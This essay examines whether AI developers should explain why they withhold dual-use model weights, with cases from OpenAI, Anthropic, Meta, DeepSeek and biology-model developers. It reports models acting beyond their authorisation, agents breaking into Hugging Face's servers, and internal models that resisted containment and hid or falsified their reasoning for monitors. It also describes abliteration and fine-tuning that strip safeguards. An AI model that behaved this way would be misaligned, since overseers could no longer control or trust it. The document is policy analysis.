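# Should developers explain why they withhold the weights of dual-use AI models?

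## What does it mean to withhold model weights, and what is there to explain?

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, which determine what it does. A developer can publish them so that anyone can download and run the model. Withholding them means choosing not to publish them, even if people can use the model in some other way. Some developers withhold weights for commercial reasons. Others cite safety, because the most capable models are dual-use, meaning they are useful both for beneficial work and for causing serious harm. For instance, a model that finds software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them.

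When a company keeps a model private, outsiders can't tell whether it does so to protect its revenue, to prevent an attack, or both. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, the leading American laboratories do not open even their older models, partly because they fear distillation, in which a rival trains a smaller model to copy a better one. A statement of reasons, meaning a developer's public account of why it withholds a model's weights, would at least give outsiders a claim to test.

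### What the holder of the weights can do

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. A large model has billions of them. Training sets their values by running the model over an enormous number of examples, which takes a great deal of money and computing power, but the result is a file that people can copy. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, compares a model to a helper. He says some companies control all of the customer's interactions with the helper, while others offer one that "you just get to take home".

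An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The term implies less than "open source" does. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many developers who call a release open withhold the training data or the full code. Without these, outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but the weights are the main thing they need to run it and change its behaviour.

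In a report required by a 2023 executive order, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) studied the effects of publishing model weights. One effect is that a hospital, a bank or a criminal can run the model privately on their own machines, without sending any data to the developer. Another is that people can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data they choose. Fine-tuning takes far less skill, money and computing power than building a model, and people can use it to teach the model a language that was underrepresented in the original training data or to remove the model's safeguards.

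Those safeguards come in two layers, and publication weakens both. A company that hosts a model usually runs filters and monitoring around it, which a downloaded copy lacks. The copy is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but whoever holds it can undo that training. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn, in joint guidance described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections while leaving its performance intact. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users sometimes do this by accident. Others do it on purpose through abliteration, a technique that makes a model stop refusing requests. CBS News counted more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models. That count shows how common the practice is,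 but not how many of those models could help anyone do serious harm.

Hosted models have weak safeguards too. Users "jailbreak" them by finding wordings that get past the refusals. But a company that hosts its model can watch for abuse and respond, which a developer can't do when people run published weights on their own computers. In 2026, for example, Anthropic banned and reported accounts whose holders had misused its model Claude.

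A developer also cannot take the weights back once it has released them. It can ask a hosting site to delete the file, but people who already have copies can pass them on. The French company Mistral AI published its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. NTIA observes that the largest and most heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, where a legal takedown demand is more likely to work. Small models can escape such demands because some of them run on a personal device, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

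Unlike publication, withholding can be reversed, which favours caution when evidence is limited. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company that published the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026, argues in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that a model withheld today can become less risky as the world around it changes. A good reason for withholding can therefore go out of date, which affects what an explanation has to contain.

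### From download to internal use

Developers have many options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud or API, downloadable, and fully open. (An API is a connection that lets other programs use a model.) Four of these options come up often in arguments about withholding.

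Letting people download a model's weights gives the public the most access. Moonshot, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of Kimi K3, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter the model.

Managed access, which companies often call trusted access, means giving a model or data only to users the provider has checked, with stricter checks for riskier material. In NTIA's example, a developer might give the weights to vetted researchers and no one else. A developer might also keep the weights but let vetted users work with the model. Thinking Machines Lab proposes such arrangements for people who defend computer systems.

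With hosted use, the public can query the model, but it runs on computers the company controls. Claude works this way. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces the rationale to the researcher Toby Shevlane, who used the term "structured access" for offering a model through an interface where the developer can enforce rules, monitor use and cut off people's access.

The most restrictive arrangement is to use a model only internally. In 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic independently found weaknesses in part of the internet's cryptography while testing their companies' unreleased models, according to a joint statement that OpenAI published on December 5.

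One model can sit at several of these points at once. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) notes that Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion both through a website and as a direct download. A model can also move from one point to another. In a staged release, a developer publishes a model in steps, usually starting with smaller or weaker versions, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. Each step can instead make the model more open. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested releasing research papers first, then an API, and then the weights once people understand the model's safety better.

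### Four decisions that go by one name

When people say that a company "did not release" a model, they may mean any of four decisions. A reason that supports one of them may not support another.

Often a company withholds only the weights and still lets the public use the model. The model's danger cannot then be the whole reason for withholding them. The company has to explain which misuse it could no longer see, and which safeguards it could no longer keep in place, if it released the weights. The clearest current example of a rule for this decision comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built its reputation on open weights. In December 2026 it published a policy under which it assesses downloadable weights and its own hosted service separately. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that approval for the website or the API does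 not carry over to the weights, and that DeepSeek has not yet closed any model under the policy.

DeepSeek decides whether to release a model's weights by comparing the model with existing ones, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). It sorts each model into one of three tiers, separately for cyberattack, chemical and biological risk, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If a model falls below the strongest existing open-weight model in an area, the company may publish its weights. If it matches or exceeds that model, the company must first do more analysis, reduce the risk and obtain approval. If it reaches the global frontier, the weights stay private unless the company has documented a sufficient margin of safety below its "red lines". DeepSeek must also test candidates for release with its hosted service's protections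 removed, because downloaders would not have those protections. The record of the safety margin is internal, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). Outsiders can therefore learn a good deal from the policy about how the company will decide, but less about any single case.

A developer that withholds a whole model has more to justify than one that withholds only the weights. General release means making a model usable by the public, with or without its weights. A developer that refuses general release on grounds of danger must explain why filters, monitoring and account bans would not be enough. If it gives no explanation, its reason is especially hard to infer, because an unreleased model may be dangerous, unfinished or too expensive to run for customers.

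A developer that removes the danger from a model and then publishes it is not withholding the weights. It can do this by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. For example, the makers of a biological AI model (one trained mainly on biological data such as DNA or protein sequences, rather than on ordinary text) might omit the genomes of viruses that infect people. Thinking Machines Lab calls it an active research question whether this works for general-purpose models. Even so, companies have begun to publish models with deliberately reduced abilities. Alibaba and Tencent both released advanced models with weakened offensive cyber skills in 2026, according to the Bulgarian report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. In such cases, the developer should explain what it removed and how hard it would be for someone to restore it by fine-tuning.

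Finally, a developer may plan to publish the weights later, perhaps to give others time to fix the flaws that the model can find. The period between a developer's discovery of a dangerous capability and the model's wide availability is an embargo window. A reason for delay is incomplete without an account of what would end the delay. The window may be short whatever the developer does. Hedlin reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models in cyber capability by four to seven months. A developer that withholds one of the best models because nobody can yet download an equally capable one could lose that justification within a year.

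DeepSeek's policy allows several of these decisions. If the company finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can suspend publication, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability. If it announced only that it had "restricted" a model, readers would not know which of these it had done.

### Releasing, explaining, reporting

People in this debate also conflate three possible duties. A duty to release would require a developer to make the weights available. A duty to explain would require it to tell the public why it withholds them. A duty to report would require it to inform a regulator or another part of government, perhaps in confidence. Someone can accept any one of these duties and reject the others. For example, they can hold that a company is right to withhold its weights but still owes the public its reasons.

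The cryptography case shows that reporting a danger to the government and explaining it to the public are separate duties. OpenAI and Anthropic promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for protecting the US government's most sensitive systems, urged a faster move to new encryption and cited private disclosures by AI companies. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, noted that the agency named neither the companies nor the algorithms. For the next three days, outsiders could not tell whether the private disclosures went beyond what Anthropic had already announced. On December 5 the two companies gave the public an outline of what had happened but withheld the methods. Nobody outside the companies had the models.

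The question is only whether developers owe the public an explanation for withholding model weights, which leaves open whether they should release them.

### Who needs the explanation

Members of the public have quite different uses for an explanation. Most citizens cannot assess a test of virology knowledge, but they can reasonably ask whether a danger threatens them now, who made the decision, and whether the company also gains commercially from it. The joint statement on cryptography answered the first question by saying that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat.

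Scientists need more detail, including how the developer tested the model, so that they can judge whether the tests support the conclusion, and how to apply for access if their own work depends on the model. Other developers need to know which capability of concern (a specific thing a model can do that could enable large-scale harm) led to the decision, and how strong it had to be. Otherwise they cannot tell whether they should withhold the weights of their own next model. Özcan and colleagues found that, as of 2025, one company could freely publish a model of a kind that another considered too dangerous, and outsiders could not verify that either had followed its own safety framework.

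Defenders, the people who protect computer networks or public health, need to know what to fix and how soon. Withholding weights also makes some of their work harder. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models for part of its investigation because the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified its analysis as an attack and blocked it. A developer that withholds a model useful for defence therefore owes defenders some explanation of how to work without it or how to get managed access.

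Developers can give regulators the most detail, because regulators can keep test results and methods confidential. The public usually gets much less, through a system card. This is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, and attackers can read it too.

### Why a reason can itself be dangerous

An information hazard is a risk that arises because true information spreads. Model weights are an extreme case, but an explanation for withholding them can also be an information hazard. If a developer keeps a model private because the model found a way to break a widely used cipher, fully stating the evidence would reveal the method even though the model stayed private.

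Shorter explanations carry similar but smaller risks. Naming the cipher doesn't reveal the method, but skilled attackers would learn where to look and that the search will succeed. Even saying only that some cipher is weak may encourage people to store intercepted messages in the hope of reading them later, which the NSA warned adversaries were already doing. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote in a post quoted in WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, "No, we can't give you all the details yet."

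Warnings that give little detail are harder to act on and to assess. The NSA could advise owners of national security systems to list their vulnerable algorithms and prepare to replace them quickly, and the owners could do this without knowing the method. But defenders who do not know which algorithm is weak cannot decide which system to repair first. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a vague warning is serious or exaggerated, and Sabin writes that earlier rumours of AI breakthroughs against encryption had proved overblown. The danger of disclosure depends on the level of detail, so a developer that cannot publish its method may still be able to publish the type of harm, the kind of test it ran, or the name of the body that checked the result.

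## How have developers of general-purpose models explained holding back?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019). OpenAI released a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full weights, the training data and the training code. OpenAI said it did this because people might use GPT-2 to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was one of the authors.

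### GPT-2 and the missing evidence

OpenAI supported its decision with samples of GPT-2's writing, including a fluent news report about unicorns in the Andes. The samples were convincing for a few paragraphs, but they didn't show how much the model would help a propagandist who could already hire writers cheaply. OpenAI published no measurement of this marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do by other means. The company called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

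Many researchers objected to OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-2 private. Anima Anandkumar, who worked on machine learning at Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making it harder for other scientists to reproduce the work. In *Dear OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Hugh Zhang compared GPT-2 with Photoshop. He argued that people learned to distrust doctored photographs because the software was everywhere, and that withholding GPT-2 would only delay the same lesson about text.

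OpenAI released the model in four steps, publishing versions with 124 million weights in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model in November. In May it listed what it considered before each step, including how easily people could produce coherent text with each size, how soon others were likely to replicate the model, and whether anyone was misusing the versions already out. Meanwhile it gave the larger versions to research groups studying misuse and detection. It was now clearer than in February that new evidence could change the decision.

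In August 2019, before OpenAI released the full GPT-2, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, published their own model of the same size. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. They argued that since others could do the same, publishing would at least help researchers learn to detect machine-written text. OpenAI still withheld the original for more than ten weeks after that.

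When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in 2019, it also published its findings on misuse in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, whose lead author was Irene Solaiman. The company had found people discussing misuse on online forums, but no strong evidence that anyone had carried it out. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that they could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. In a survey by Cornell researchers, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version half its size. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone.

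The absence of visible misuse is weak evidence either way. A search of public forums would miss misuse by a government's propaganda office, and the strongest version was unavailable for most of the period. But OpenAI had stated its reason in a form that outsiders could dispute and partly test, and it then reported a result that did little to support its original fear.

TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Amodei held back the company's first Claude chatbot in 2022 for more internal safety testing because he wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. Testing the model could not have shown whether launching it would start such a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," Amodei told the magazine in 2024, adding that it was "not totally clear-cut".

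### gpt-oss: testing what a downloader could do

OpenAI did not publish the weights of another large language model until August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Sam Altman, its chief executive, postponed the release twice that summer. In June he said the research team had done something unexpected that was worth waiting for. In July he said OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, because it could not take the weights back once they were out. The July explanation applies to releasing weights, not to hosted use.

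OpenAI published its evidence when it released gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, which they called malicious fine-tuning. They trained it to stop refusing requests. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it by trial and error on tasks related to creating biological threats. For cyberattacks, they trained it on exercises in which it had to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

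Wallace and colleagues then compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below the "High" risk level in its own safety policy. The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 in both fields. They also compared it with open-weight models that were already available, such as those from DeepSeek and Moonshot. It did slightly better than these models on some biology tests but was not much of an advance on them. Outside experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations.

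This is much better evidence than OpenAI offered for GPT-2, because it measures marginal risk and assumes that the attacker has removed the safeguards. But a well-funded attacker might find a better training method later, when OpenAI could no longer respond. The study also supported publishing the weights, so it does not show how OpenAI would have explained withholding them permanently. And outsiders can repeat the tests and check the scores only because the weights are public.

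### Meta's change of policy

Meta was for years the best-known American advocate of open weights. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that openness was safer and also good for Meta, which didn't make its money by selling access to models. He later wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) that very advanced AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In April 2026 the company launched Muse Spark and kept its weights private. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said it planned to open-source future versions.

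Zuckerberg gave investors a fuller account in July 2025. He said that Meta had never published everything, that its largest models were becoming impractical for most people to run, and that publishing them might mainly help competitors. He also mentioned the safety concerns that would come with superintelligence. This account is more candid than most such statements because it includes a commercial motive as well as a safety one. But outsiders can't tell from it which motive led Meta to withhold Muse Spark's weights, and a plan to open later versions is hard to reconcile with a concern that models become more dangerous as they improve.

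Meta did have a way to separate safety reasons from other reasons for withholding weights. Under the *Frontier AI Framework* it published in 2025, Meta would not release a model it rated "high" risk for cyberattack or for chemical and biological weapons until it had reduced the risk. Meta can still withhold the weights of a model rated below that level, but the framework gives no safety reason for doing so. To explain its decision on Muse Spark, Meta would need to give the model's rating and say whether the decision depended on it.

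### Mythos Preview: a system card without a general release

In April 2026 Anthropic published a long system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to offer to the public. Anthropic said the model had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that general access would be dangerous before defenders had time to prepare. Instead, it gave access to a group of companies and other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, under a programme called Project Glasswing. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

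Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Outsiders could examine only the few flaws that software makers had already repaired, because more than 99% were still open to attack when Anthropic made the announcement. For some of the unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, short codes that will later let it prove what it had found.

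The UK's AI Security Institute separately tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network. It was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The result supports Anthropic's general claim, and the institute doesn't profit when people believe the model is powerful. But the simulated network had no human defenders, so the test doesn't show that the model could defeat a well-guarded company.

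Anthropic said in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published framework for deciding when a model needs stronger protections, had not required it to withhold the model. The company had used its judgement. That may have been wise, but another developer could not tell from the policy how capable at hacking a model must be before Anthropic would withhold it.

According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei said in October that Anthropic first had models of this class in February but did not make them generally available until June, once it had stronger safeguards against cyberattack. He counted this among nine decisions that had cost the company commercially. He wrote, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

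That explanation covers the limit on use but does not directly address the weights, which Anthropic still kept private in June. A reader can infer the reason, since a downloaded copy would lack the new safeguards. But the case for withholding the weights also depends on what other models people can download. Constantin reports that by October Anthropic considered GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with public weights, nearly equal to Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If that is right, publishing the original Mythos weights would add less risk than it would have in April, at least for this kind of attack.

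A company can also withhold a model without giving a safety reason. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data, and said it had no plans to release it. The company told the news site Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Without that answer, many readers would have assumed that Model 2 was too dangerous. They had some grounds to worry, since Anthropic said in the risk report that it was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

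### Autumn 2026: releases shelved, restricted and postponed

OpenAI attributed its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September to how the model behaved when people used it as intended. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. It could therefore harm an honest customer without anyone intending it, for instance by using an account without permission.

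OpenAI named a type of failure but gave outsiders little information for judging how large the problem was. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation. He wanted independent oversight of such decisions. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, agreed that OpenAI was right to withhold the model, which he compared to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but said the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Both endorsed the decision without being able to assess it, perhaps because there is little reason to object when a company declines to sell a product it considers faulty.

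Two days later Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model at the time. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes the model as withheld from the public "for now" and available only to selected users. Google soon released the rest of the Gemini 4 family. It rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Anthropic and a weak source for more precise details. To usefully explain what would end the restriction on Argon, Google would need to name the safeguard or test result that separated it from the models Google released.

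On November 30, Amodei (2026) gave that autumn's most detailed explanation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argued that stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable" but that companies should slow down enough to make it safe. He announced delays in training one model and releasing others, and gave different reasons for the two decisions.

Anthropic delayed a model it had not yet begun to train, moving the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that the main purposes were to secure the company's model weights and to improve alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. He would extend it "if we are not satisfied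 with our safety and security progress by January", as quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Only Anthropic can say whether that condition has been met.

Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic also put off the general release of some finished frontier models until it could detect and prevent misuse to a higher standard. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* likewise refers to some launches, whereas Scripps News describes a pause on the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier that month, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Outsiders need to know which models are postponed before they can judge whether the reason applies to those models.

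In support of the announcement, Anthropic said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and was moving over 100 more employees to safety work. These figures show that the company is spending money on the problem, but not how dangerous the postponed models are or how far the present safeguards fall short. It is also unclear how much the delay hurts Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. One day's trading in a newly listed company proves little, but it is a reason not to assume that every announcement of restraint involves a sacrifice.

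In a September essay quoted in Ball (2026), *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Amodei conceded that although Anthropic's system cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". He proposed bringing in outside evaluators with the same access as employees, which Anthropic has begun to do. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi, a sympathetic critic of the company, writes that the evaluators have not received the full access promised because the laboratories have intellectual property to protect. Commercial secrecy can therefore limit outside checks on a company's safety claims even when the company wants them.

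### What employees told Axios

Some people inside the companies think the delays may never end. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies, who said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. The models had proved difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Researchers also said the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it for the people monitoring them. Some staff thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

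Mills's sources were anonymous and she published no test results, so outsiders cannot check how widespread the belief is or whether the evidence justifies it. The number of sources makes it unlikely that she was reporting one faction's complaint. Neither company denied the problem in its reply. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

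That reply shows that some of the explanations above are incomplete. Keeping a model inside the company removes most of the danger if the concern is that criminals would misuse it. But if the company cannot control the model, its own employees' use is dangerous too, and an explanation that mentions only the public release leaves out part of the risk. Mills reports that some people see keeping the most advanced models inside the leading companies, which would sell products built with them, as a solution. This arrangement would also protect those companies from competition, so they would have to show that the danger was real.

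### Has a Chinese developer held weights back?

Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so it would be significant if one of them kept a model private for safety reasons. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 comes closest to this, though the company has not yet withheld a model's weights under it. The policy is still a large change from a year earlier, when Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised the company for publishing the weights of its V3.2 model with a system card that mentioned no pre-release safety evaluations. Transformer acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run such tests without publishing the results.

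Other Chinese developers have limited what they publish. Alibaba and Tencent released the weakened models described earlier. In 2025 Alibaba also kept the weights of Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max private while publishing smaller models from the same family, as a company would if it wanted to charge for its best product and give away the rest. In these cases, neither company named a specific danger as its reason for keeping a particular model's weights private.

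### Do closed developers explain their private weights at all?

Most of the explanations developers gave in 2026 concern who may use a model and when. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the weights of their leading models, so they would have kept the weights of GPT-6.1 Astra, Mythos Preview and Gemini 4 Argon private even if every test had gone well. Explanations for withholding weights appear in older, more general statements.

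In 2020, OpenAI explained why it was offering GPT-3 through an API and not publishing the weights. In the announcement, *OpenAI API*, it said that selling access would pay for its research, that the model was too large and expensive for most people to run, and that it could respond to misuse more easily if it controlled access. Only the last is a safety reason, and OpenAI did not say whether that reason alone would have been enough.

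OpenAI said less as competition grew. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites both competition and safety as reasons for disclosing nothing about the model's size, training data or methods. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at that point, though he expected this to change. He also said that OpenAI's earlier openness had been a mistake. He was talking about research in general as well as weights. Senior figures at these companies rarely rank the two motives in public, and his ranking suggests that readers should be careful with statements that mention only safety.

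Anthropic has explained most clearly why it does not want its weights to be stolen. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it announced stronger security for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it was acting as a precaution and had not established that the model was this capable. One measure limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. Because the files are very large, a thief would need a long time to copy them, which would give the company a better chance of noticing.

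An argument for protecting model weights from theft is also an argument against publishing them, since criminals could simply download published weights. But it applies only to models that would be dangerous in criminals' hands, and Anthropic has kept the weights of its weaker models private too. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company recently built restricted computing clusters to make it harder for hackers to steal both its model weights and its underlying technology, and that it plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. Such clusters would be worth building for either purpose alone, so outsiders cannot infer from them whether Anthropic would publish a model's weights if it became convinced that they were harmless.

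## How have developers of biology and chemistry models explained holding back?

OpenAI and Anthropic routinely keep their best weights private, so few people expect a new reason for each model. In biology, however, universities produce most of the publicly documented AI models, according to *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. Carter and Butchello (2026) interviewed developers for *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* and found that the academics who build these models want to publish them, and that most scientific journals and many funders require open data and tools. Some of those developers had negotiated with publishers over what they could withhold. A biologist who withholds weights may therefore have to give an editor reasons that readers never see.

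Biologists also tend to know earlier than developers of general-purpose AI what a model could do. In *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) give the example of EVEScape, whose developers built it to predict which mutations help a virus escape the immune system. They contrast this with general-purpose AI, where dangerous abilities emerge unintentionally, and argue that biologists should therefore review risks before training. The developer of a purpose-built model should know its main ability in advance, and could write the reason for withholding it before the model exists. Writing the reason that early is harder for foundation models, which developers train on a broad range of sequences so that others can adapt them to many tasks.

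Withholding the weights alone often achieves less in biology. Carter and Butchello point out that if the code and training data are public, a competent person with enough computing power can train an equivalent model. Many biological models are small. Among those whose developers reported the computing power used, Epoch AI found that the least demanding took about a day to train on a single graphics chip. An explanation that covers only the weights is therefore incomplete unless the developer has also restricted the data or the code, or can show that retraining would cost too much.

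### How many biology models have safeguards?

Hanke and colleagues write that fewer than 1.5% of more than 1,100 biological AI models had any safeguards against misuse. The figure comes from Epoch AI, which searched about 34,000 papers and identified 1,196 models released since September 2024. It found documented safeguards in 3.2% of them. Most of those were leading general-purpose language models, which Epoch AI included because people use them for biology. Without these, the share is 1.4%, or about 17 models.

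Epoch AI counted three main kinds of safeguard: blocking harmful outputs, restricting who can use the model, and removing dangerous sequences from the training data. It used a language model to extract most of the information, and its staff then checked every entry that reported a safeguard. The count therefore probably includes few false reports, but it could omit safeguards that the language model failed to extract or that developers never wrote down. Epoch AI did not assess whether any of the safeguards worked.

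The low figure is less alarming because most biological models pose no substantial risk, according to Hanke and colleagues. A model that predicts how well a drug dissolves, for example, doesn't need a virus filter. The scarcity of risk assessments is more worrying. Epoch AI found that only 2.5% of models had a documented risk assessment before release, and 60% of those were leading language models. That leaves about a dozen other models with a documented assessment. The remaining developers may have had good reasons for their decisions, but outsiders have no record of them.

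Only about 23% of the models had public weights, while 58% had public code for running them and 46% had public training data. Hardly any of these developers reported a safeguard, so most of those who withheld weights probably did so for reasons other than safety, such as commercial plans or the trouble of hosting the files. Nobody will notice that a biologist withheld weights for safety unless the biologist says so.

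Epoch AI also held back information about safeguards, removing it from the public version of its database and offering it on request to people with a legitimate interest. The information would presumably help someone look for a capable model without safeguards.

### The molecules that Urbina and colleagues did not publish

In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues tested whether software they used to look for medicines could find poisons instead. Two of the four authors, including Urbina, worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina. They ran the test after a Swiss government laboratory invited the company to speak about how new technology might affect chemical weapons. In less than six hours the software proposed about 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold, including the nerve agent VX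 and other known chemical weapons.

The researchers published the result but kept the list of molecules private, and they did not make any of the new ones. They had little need to explain why, since the list might have helped someone choose a poison and would have added little to the warning. But outsiders could not check how many of the molecules would actually be toxic, and the researchers could not check either without laboratory tests.

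Withholding the list of molecules left most of the danger in place. Urbina and colleagues acknowledged that other people could do something similar with widely available software and data, and that deleting the molecules would not erase the knowledge of how to generate them again. The harder decision was whether to publish the warning, because it could give the idea to people who had not thought of it. They judged that researchers in their field needed the warning, since they themselves had worked in drug discovery for years without seriously considering misuse. They also recommended that developers offer such models through an API and share code and data on request.

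### AlphaMissense: a reason in one sentence

In *Accurate Proteome-Wide Missense Variant Effect Prediction with AlphaMissense* (2023), Jun Cheng and colleagues described a Google DeepMind model that predicts whether a small change in a human protein is likely to cause disease. They published the model's code and its predictions for all 71 million possible such changes, but kept the trained weights private. They said they did this to prevent the model's use in potentially unsafe applications.

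That sentence gives a safety motive but does not identify the application. The concern may have been that someone could use the model to study mutations in a pathogen's proteins, but Cheng and colleagues did not say whether they had tested this or how well it worked. They also did not compare the risk with that of models anyone could already download. A month earlier, Nadav Brandes and colleagues had published similar predictions for human proteins using ESM1b, a model whose weights were public. AlphaMissense was more accurate on the standard tests of human mutations, but those tests do not measure how much more it would have helped someone trying to cause harm.

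The decision probably did little harm to most medical users, because they could look up the predictions they needed. It did more harm to researchers who wanted to apply the model to other species or find out why it made a particular mistake. The developers had not named a capability of concern that these researchers could dispute, or a test result that might later change the decision.

### AlphaFold 3 and the missing code

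AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's next important biology model, caused a much larger argument. It predicts the shapes that proteins form together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. *Nature* published the paper on it, by Josh Abramson and colleagues, in May 2024 without the code or the weights. Readers got pseudocode, which describes a program's steps but cannot be run. Scientists could use the model on a website, but at first only for ten predictions a day, with limits on which drug-like molecules they could include and no commercial use.

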